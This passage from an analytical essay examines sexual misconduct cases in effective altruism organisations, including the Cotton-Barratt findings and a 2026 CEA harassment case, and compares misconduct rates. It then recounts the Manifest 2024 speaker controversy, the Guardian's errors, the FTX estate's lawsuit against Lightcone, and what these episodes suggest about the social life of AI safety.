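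Many members said the problem was real. One woman, who had spent seven years in a mostly male part of EA, said she had never reported anything, at first because she was a teenager and assumed she was misreading senior researchers' remarks, and later because much of the behaviour was deniable. An invitation, for example, might have been about research or a date. Other women thought the reaction had gone too far, and one said it had made her less willing to report anything herself.

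### The Cotton-Barratt case

One of the unnamed men in the investigation was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former researcher at Bostrom's institute who sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the umbrella charity that then housed CEA and employed Wise. He resigned from the board on 11 February 2023. The remaining board members, including Zabel and Beckstead, said that the incident was more than five years old and that Wise had known about it since 2021.

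In *A statement and an apology*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) accepted that he had behaved badly, but added that he had thought of the woman as a friend with whom he spoke unusually frankly and that he had played no part in the decision about the job she was interviewing for. He also regretted four other occasions on which he had told someone in EA that he was attracted to them. He wrote that he had known formal authority mattered but had been "pretty blind" to the power that came from being older and better connected. The woman told him that she had left his name out of the article to draw attention to systemic issues.

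Effective Ventures commissioned an investigation led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and published its boards' conclusions in 2024. The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, several of whom were upset by it. Some of this happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop. The boards banned him from their activities for two years from his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct. He called the findings broadly accurate but said the one about repeated contact confused him.

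The boards also found that the community health team had made important, unintentional mistakes. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and no rule required her to hand the case to someone else. There was also no policy on when to inform the boards, and few people checked her decisions. She had told two board members part of the story, but told the full boards only after the article came out. A forum member asked whether anyone would have removed Cotton-Barratt without the press coverage. Wise said she hoped she would eventually have told the board, but admitted that she might not have.

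A popular comment under the findings vouched for Cotton-Barratt's character because the commenter had known him for a long time. Another member replied that a man's good behaviour towards his peers is poor evidence of how he treats junior women. EA's leaders had made a similar mistake with Bankman-Fried.

### Bloomberg and the urgency of AI risk

Bloomberg's report of 7 March 2023 tied the misconduct much more closely to AI. It drew on interviews with eight women in the overlapping communities of rationalism, EA and AI safety. Five of them alleged assault or other sexual misconduct. Three named women appear in both Bloomberg's report and the earlier investigation, so the two totals can't be added together.

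According to Bloomberg, one woman's peers dismissed stories about male leaders as minor compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. Another woman said that a prominent AI researcher had abused her, and that after she confronted him she lost job offers and speaking invitations. Others told her that such allegations harmed progress in AI safety.

These are the women's recollections, but there is a written record of one case. In 2018 two people accused a volunteer at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area organisation that runs rationality workshops, of abuse. A CFAR committee circulated a summary of its investigation into earlier claims against him. In the summary, the committee largely cleared him and called him "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy". After an outcry, CFAR apologised, disbanded the committee and banned him.

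Forum members complained that many of Bloomberg's cases were years old and came more from rationalist circles than from EA, and that the article often left out what the community had done about them. These complaints about fairness to EA are reasonable, but they matter less to an argument about AI safety, because rationalists were a large part of that field.

The women in Bloomberg's report describe people whose belief in AI risk led them to excuse misconduct. The demographic critique usually treats that belief as an effect rather than a cause, claiming that a narrow group came to overrate AI risk. Using AI risk to excuse misconduct does not show that concern about the risk is mistaken. The excuse was also bad on its own terms, since a field that thinks it has little time should not drive out researchers.

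### The 2026 findings at CEA

After the Cotton-Barratt case, the community health team promised clearer policies and better oversight. On 27 February 2026 a former CEA employee published an account of her experience there. In late 2024 a male colleague had sent HR, the chief executive and three others a long document of workplace complaints, which included sexualised material about her and speculation about her mental health. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 staff eventually had access to the document.

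By her account, nobody acted to protect her for about nine months, and CEA never officially told her that the document existed. She knew of it only because a recipient told her informally. As she understood it, the community health team tried to step in, but CEA told the team to stay out of an HR matter.

She complained in August 2025, and in October outside lawyers concluded that the document amounted to harassment. CEA ordered her and the colleague not to contact each other but kept them in the same office and invited both to the same events. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second external investigator then found sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act. The investigator also found that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, as British employers have been legally required to do since October 2024. The colleague had left by the end of the appeal. CEA apologized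 to the complainant in writing and agreed to a settlement that left her free to publish.

The chief executive of CEA publicly apologised for both personal and organisational inaction, explaining that staff had read the document as a complaint about a colleague, which an employer must keep confidential and must not punish. Staff had therefore focused on the complaint and missed the harm in the document itself. The chief executive accepted that CEA should have begun an investigation without waiting for her, and doubted that ordinary HR training would fix everything.

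She replied that a document shared with 11 people was hardly a confidential complaint. She also pointed out that she was able to complain only because one recipient had gone against the organisation's wishes. The explanation might account for the early months, but not for October, when CEA already had a finding of harassment and still expected her to share an office with the man.

She herself blamed the group's culture, in which people deferred to leaders and habitually assumed that everyone in the group meant well. CEA had already rewritten its harassment policy after an earlier case, and some of the people who received the document were responsible for receiving reports.

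### Whether EA is worse than elsewhere

After each new case, people argue again about whether sexual misconduct is more common in EA than elsewhere. Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, counted 19 cases of interpersonal harm that the community health team had handled in 2021, and judged that three to six of them clearly involved sexual misconduct. He estimated that the community had 4,700 to 10,000 people, so the yearly rate of such cases was 0.03–0.13%. The yearly rate of reports at Harvard, Stanford and MIT is 0.6–2%. He concluded that nobody had shown EA to be unusually bad.

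The comparison with universities is weaker than it looks, because they have offices with legal duties to handle complaints and many of their students live on campus, whereas CEA's team relies on people choosing to approach it, often about someone they met at a party. Young himself notes that Durham, his old university, rose towards the top of the British rankings for reported assaults after it made reporting easier.

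Dividing by all members also hides the effect of EA's male majority. If the six cases in his upper estimate all involved women, and women are about 26% of 4,700 people, the rate among women is about 0.5%, nearly four times the rate among all members. The same adjustment would only roughly double the universities' rates, because about half their students are women. EA's rate would still be lower, but by a smaller factor.

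Complaints also don't capture everything. One woman replied to Young that men had hit on her at more than half of the ten or so EA conferences she had attended, and at none of about twenty other professional conferences. She hadn't reported any of it, partly because EA is both a social and a professional scene and she wasn't sure what its rules were. By contrast, a member who worked in Washington described groping at work events there as normal, and had found EA's organisers far more helpful.

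*EA, Rationality, Sexual Assault, and Liability* makes the much larger claim that its author knew of thirty incidents for which CEA or another EA organisation might be legally liable. The count is the author's own, and nobody has published a check of it.

A fair comparison would need an anonymous survey of effective altruists and of people of similar age, sex and occupation in the same cities, such as other Bay Area tech workers. Both groups would answer the same questions about specific behaviour over a fixed period, and the survey would include people who had left. Universities already do something similar, and one survey went to students at ten American universities in the same month (The Harvard Crimson, 2024).

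The reported rate depends heavily on the exact wording. In that survey, according to The Harvard Independent, 32.8% of Harvard students had experienced harassing behaviour, but only 15.7% had experienced harassment, which the survey defined as behaviour that disrupted their work or studies or created a hostile environment.

The survey evidence on EA is thin. In a survey of readers of Scott Alexander's blog, 18% of women who identified with EA said they had experienced sexual harassment at work, compared with 20% of other women, and 57% and 61% said they had experienced it outside work. But these are lifetime figures, so they include harassment from before the women joined EA, and both groups read the same rationalist blog. The member who cited the figures doubted that they proved anything.

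Better data may exist. CEA's *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people* (2023) said its project might find either that things were really bad or that they were not. *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) launched a dedicated harassment survey that December at CEA's request. Young could find no published output from CEA's project, which included about 40 interviews, and the harassment survey's results do not seem to have been published either.

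Some members think the comparison is beside the point. AbsurdlyMax (2026) wrote in *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem* that it felt irrelevant whether EA did better or worse than others. The former CEA employee, who organised conferences, argued this more carefully in reply to Young. If 10% of people at a typical event experienced harassment and the figure at her own events was 40%, she would badly want to know. If hers was 8%, she would work on lowering it rather than announce that it was below average. She is right about what an organiser should do, but a critic who says that EA's composition makes it unusually dangerous is making a comparison and needs comparative data to support it.

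### Composition or management

The two sets of official findings mostly support an institutional explanation. In the Cotton-Barratt case, the boards identified a conflict of interest, missing rules and weak oversight. At CEA, senior staff failed to act on a document they had. Any organisation with these faults could fail in the same way, whatever its sex ratio.

Women were among those who mishandled both cases. Wise is a woman, and so was at least one of the senior staff who read the CEA document. Hiring more women would not have been enough to prevent either failure, although a critic could say that women in a mostly male organisation learn to share its assumptions.

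However, neither investigation was designed to test whether the male majority mattered, so the lack of a finding about it doesn't count against a demographic explanation. The Cotton-Barratt findings involved an influential man and several younger women with less power, a pattern that is more likely where most senior people are men. A complaint is also more likely to reach a friend of the accused where colleagues live together and date one another. The most plausible account is that the group's composition and social life raised the risk, and weak institutions let the harm continue.

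These reports explain little about why effective altruists made AI risk a priority. Misconduct could still affect priorities indirectly, by driving out women who would have argued for different ones. One woman in Bloomberg's report left the Bay Area for Canada after she went to the police and people in the community questioned her mental health, though she still works on AI.

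## The speakers at Manifest 2024

Manifest is a yearly festival in Berkeley, California, and the controversy about it is over whom a community chooses to honour as guests. Its official subject is prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if a given event happens. If a share that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, the price implies that traders put the chance of the event at about 30%. Rationalists and effective altruists have long liked these markets because they reward people for being right. The 2024 festival, held on 7–9 June, drew about 600 people and mixed talks on forecasting, AI and finance with wrestling, karaoke and campfires.

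### Who ran the festival and who owned the venue

The critics' argument depends on links between the festival, EA and AI safety, and journalists got some of those links wrong. Manifold, a prediction market website where people bet with play money, hosted the festival. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, organised it with Rachel Weinberg and Saul Munn. Chen had also started Manifund, the funding platform that hired Caroline Ellison two years later, but Manifold and Manifund are separate organisations.

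The venue, Lighthaven, is a former hotel. Lightcone bought it for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on renovations, according to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its fundraising appeal from late 2024. The legal owner is a company belonging to CFAR, which runs rationality workshops and is also Lightcone's legal sponsor. Lightcone also runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish, so Manifest's landlord was close to the centre of the field. But Lightcone was only the landlord, and it rents Lighthaven to almost anyone who pays enough. It expected that its customers might one day include teams from AI companies whose work it condemns.

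Manifest's audience overlapped with EA's, although Manifest was not an EA event and EA funders do not seem to have paid for it. *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold*, the announcement of the first Manifest in 2023, invited "everyone in the forecasting, EA, and LW [LessWrong] communities". The 57 guests advertised for 2024 included several people well known in AI safety, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Katja Grace and Ajeya Cotra.

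### The Guardian's article and its errors

On 16 June 2024 the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston under the headline "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". They objected to these guests in particular:

- **Jonathan Anomaly**, a philosopher who had published a paper called "Defending Eugenics" in 2018. It favoured a "non-coercive" eugenics.
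- **Razib Khan**, a writer on genetics. The New York Times dropped him as a contributor a day after announcing him, because of his links to far-right publications.
- **Stephen Hsu**, a physicist who resigned as a vice-president of Michigan State University in 2020 after student groups accused him of promoting scientific racism.
- **Brian Chau**, who ran a group that wants AI development to go faster, and who had called the United States a "Black supremacist" country.
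- **Richard Hanania**, a right-wing writer who had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s.

They also called Robin Hanson, an economist who did early work on prediction markets, "misogynistic".

Readers soon found mistakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, listed several on Twitter, and Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by someone who had attended, collected these and others:

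- Wilson and Winston called Manifund a prediction market that Manifold ran. It is an independent grant programme.
- They named Lightcone Infrastructure as the sole member of the company that owns Lighthaven. The sole member is CFAR.
- They named Habryka as that company's registered agent, which he was not.
- They wrote that FTX money had helped to buy Lighthaven, which Habryka denied.
- They wrote that Habryka had not answered a request for comment. He said that he never received one.

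Quillette complained that the Guardian took nearly two days to make the necessary corrections and that its article lumped together people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it will kill everyone.

These errors are embarrassing, but none affects the main allegation about the guests. The organisers had published the guest list themselves, and everyone named above was on it.

Quillette also defended some of the guests individually. Its defence of Anomaly is the strongest. He uses "eugenics" to mean things like choosing a partner for their traits or screening embryos, but many readers will have taken the word to mean forced sterilisation. The defence of Chau is much weaker. Chau had called George Floyd a domestic abuser, and Quillette corrected this by saying that Floyd's conviction was for aggravated robbery, but treated the difference as minor.

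Hanania had apologised for his white-nationalist writing, which was more than a decade old, but that apology doesn't cover a 2023 post in which he wrote that America needed more "policing, incarceration, and surveillance of black people". Forum members also argued at length about a tweet in which he called some people "animals". Hanania told one of them that he had meant criminals and those who make excuses for them, but others thought he plainly meant black people.

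### The FTX estate's claim

FTX's bankrupt estate had sued in May 2024 for almost $5 million. *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), the docket on PacerMonitor, lists CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure and the company that holds the hotel as defendants. Habryka said that about $4 million of this was grants, nearly all of which Lightcone had spent by the time FTX collapsed. The other $1 million was a deposit on the hotel that FTX had covered. It was still with a title company, which holds money while a property sale goes through. The sale closed a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and afterwards nobody he knew at FTX was there to collect the deposit.

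The Guardian was therefore more accurate about the purchase than its critics acknowledged. FTX helped to secure the hotel, even though its deposit never became part of the price. A forum member who had read the complaint noted that the article's account of the money mostly matched it, and newspapers routinely report allegations from lawsuits. The first half of the headline is also accurate, since the FTX Future Fund funded Lightcone. "Racist ties" is an inference drawn mainly from the guest list of a customer who rented Lightcone's building.

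Lightcone had ignored some of the estate's letters in 2023 on the advice of lawyers, which Habryka later thought was "kind of a mistake". It then offered about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had, and the estate refused without making a counter-offer. They settled before the end of 2024. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* says Lightcone returned around half of what the Future Fund had given, or about $2 million if Habryka's figure for the grants is right. Legal fees took another 15%. Jaan Tallinn, a major AI safety donor, and an allied funder provided $1.7 million to help.

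None of this has much to do with race. FTX had been bankrupt for a year and a half by Manifest 2024, so it had no role in choosing the guests. Manifold had a more direct link to Bankman-Fried than the hotel did, because the Future Fund had provided some of Manifold's seed money, but that doesn't explain whom Chen invited either.

### The dispute over the invitations

Chen replied to the critics on the EA Forum. He had personally invited about 40 of the 60 or so special guests, and asked people to blame him rather than his colleagues or the venue. He had looked for people who were notable, had something interesting to share and would enjoy the festival. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful", but thought Hanania's essays and their professional dealings showed there was more to him than provocation.

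Chen gave two general reasons for inviting such people. The first, which came from Scott Alexander, was that thinkers should be judged by their best ideas, because a reader can keep a few brilliant ideas and throw away the bad ones. The second was that a prediction market only works if people disagree enough to bet against each other, so a festival about prediction markets should welcome disagreement. Chau, for example, was there to debate Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. That is a good reason to invite Chau, because a debate about pausing AI needs someone who opposes the pause.

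Alexander's principle is harder to apply to a guest list, because other guests can't avoid a person at dinner the way a reader can skip an author's bad essays. One forum member also doubted that anyone could separate the good ideas from the bad so neatly, since someone who reasons badly about race may reason badly about other things.

Chen also reported that attendees gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 on the feedback form for whether they would recommend Manifest to a friend. That average excludes people who stayed away because of the guests.

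The most useful account came from an attendee who wrote under a pseudonym because they feared that criticism might damage their standing among rationalists. They had mostly had a great time, thought the Guardian's article was flawed and a bit unfair in calling Hanson "misogynistic", and had seen no strong evidence of wrongdoing by Lightcone. But they agreed with the article's main point and described an undercurrent of interest in human biodiversity, the belief in genetic racial differences that had come up in the controversy over Bostrom's email. Some people tested strangers by professing an interest in "demographics" and watching how they reacted before saying anything more explicit.

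By this attendee's count, eight people from the eugenics or human biodiversity camp were billed as guests at Manifest or at LessOnline, a writers' festival held at Lighthaven the weekend before. The season had more than 70 invited speakers, so these eight were at most about 11% of them. One commenter guessed that over 10% of the people present were curious about human biodiversity, but warned that such guesses are unreliable and suggested a survey. A member of the Lighthaven team objected that the attendee used "racist" both as a grave accusation and as a label for certain beliefs about genetics, without giving evidence for either.

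Many forum members wanted EA to have nothing to do with such guests. The attendee called for a clearer separation between EA and the rationalists, and a member in New York said the two groups were already much further apart there, which had made EA more welcoming. Others distinguished between banning someone who buys a ticket and using that person's name to advertise the event. Manifest could have let Hanania attend without listing him as a special guest. This would have restricted nobody's speech, and Chen's reasons for wanting disagreement at the festival don't explain why its advertising had to feature the people who disagree.

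### How a guest list changes a group

Manifest was meant to attract people like Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank. He wrote that he stayed away because of people there whose "edgy" opinions he did not find fun, though others might. He apologised for misreading one of Hanania's essays but did not change his mind about going. Rubi Hudson, who works on prediction science, wrote that an event that has lost Wildeford has "gone too far", and was hesitant to attend the next one. An admirer of some of Hanania's work told Wildeford that, if he had to choose, he would rather Wildeford stayed away than Hanania.

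Before the festival, Chen and his colleagues had worried about exactly this. Rationalists call it evaporative cooling, because a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape and leave the slower ones behind. In a group, the people who most dislike a new tendency leave first, and their departure makes the tendency stronger among those who remain. At Manifest it would work like this:

1. The organisers advertise several guests who are known for their views on race, although they invited them for other reasons.
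2. People who want to talk about race notice the names and buy tickets.
3. People who find such talk hurtful or tiresome stay away.
4. The share of attendees interested in the subject rises, so newcomers meet it more often.
5. The organisers ask the remaining attendees how it went, hear that it went well, and choose the next guests partly from the people they met.

A small change in attendance can greatly change the share of attendees who come partly to discuss race. Suppose that they are 30 of 600 attendees, or 5%. If the guest list attracts 30 more of them and puts off 60 of the others, they become 60 of 570, or 10.5%. Their share has more than doubled, although total attendance has barely changed. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

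Chen had tried to prevent this by also inviting people who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought he could have done more. By 2025 he was more worried. He said in a podcast that the speakers had probably made some people who wanted to argue about race think the conference was for them, and that people who were "more sensitive" might stop coming. A critic replied that this made the problem sound like other people's sensitivity, when racism actually harms people. Chen agreed that racism could do harm, but said he knew almost nothing about human biodiversity and had not chosen anyone for their views on it. He was open to the criticism that he should have looked into the effects of inviting them.

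The demographic critique explains a narrow group's attitudes by its membership. At Manifest, attitudes also partly explain the membership, because the organisers' rule about whom to invite affected who came. Both explanations could be true, because a group with few black members may not notice whom its guest list puts off, and so continue to have few. If the rule is part of the cause, recruiting a more varied membership won't help for long, because some of the new members will also be put off and leave.

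A festival that dropped every controversial guest would also lose some people who value open argument, like the man who preferred Hanania's company to Wildeford's. Organisers therefore influence who comes whomever they invite, and have to decide whose attendance matters most. For a festival about forecasting, keeping a commentator was probably not worth losing a professional forecaster.

### How much a forecasting festival shows about AI safety

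The episode is very weak evidence that AI safety has the wrong priorities. Manifest was a festival about betting, and anyone could buy a ticket. No AI safety organisation chose the guests, and Chau, one of those the Guardian criticised, was there to argue against the AI safety side. Nobody has shown that a guest's opinions about race affected anyone's opinions about AI.

The episode is better evidence about who feels welcome in the field's social life. Much of the field's recruitment happens informally in the Bay Area, some of it during the Lighthaven season. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* describes events there as part of how LessWrong readers become contributors, a process that usually takes three or four years and many meetings in person. Someone who goes to one event, hears a stranger speculate about the intelligence of their race and never returns has lost a way into AI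 safety, whatever the event was about. The episode doesn't show how many people this has happened to, and Wildeford was already in the field, running an AI think tank.

Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, also stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone and almost any other project that builds the rationalist community. One forum member thought the reason was racism among rationalists, because Moskovitz announced the decision soon after Manifest 2024. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove it. Lightcone says Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might hurt Moskovitz's reputation, and does not single out Manifest. Either way, AI safety's largest donor cut off the organisation that runs the field's main discussion sites, even though, according to Lightcone, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

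### Manifest in 2025 and 2026

The festival returned to Lighthaven in June 2025 with David Chee as head organiser and Chen as an adviser. The website for Manifest (2025) gave top billing to 16 guests, led by the statistician Nate Silver. Of the five people at the start of the Guardian's list of objections, Hanania and Hsu appeared only in a second list, of people with "good odds" of coming, alongside Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about race and IQ. Anomaly, Khan and Chau were on neither list. Being listed did not guarantee attendance. Visitors could bet on whether the top guests would turn up, and the odds on two of them ended at 0%.

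The advertised programme was mostly about markets, politics and AI. Manifest's *Schedule* included a session by Alexander on forecasting transformative AI and one by Hanson on whether prediction markets could fix culture. The organisers had made the controversial guests less prominent but still used some of their names to promote the event.

For 2026 Manifund advertised for a new lead organiser, whose duties would include finding speakers and marketing the festival "to the right audiences". The announcement, *Come to Manifest 2026 (June 12-14)* (2026), listed AI safety among the fields from which the organisers hoped to draw people. It promised "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines", and asked readers to help fill the festival with thoughtful, kind people. These promises address some of Chen's earlier worries, but the announcement gave no rule for choosing speakers. Chen's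 own approach to invitations had not changed much, since he invited Ellison to Manifest 2026 because of her blog.
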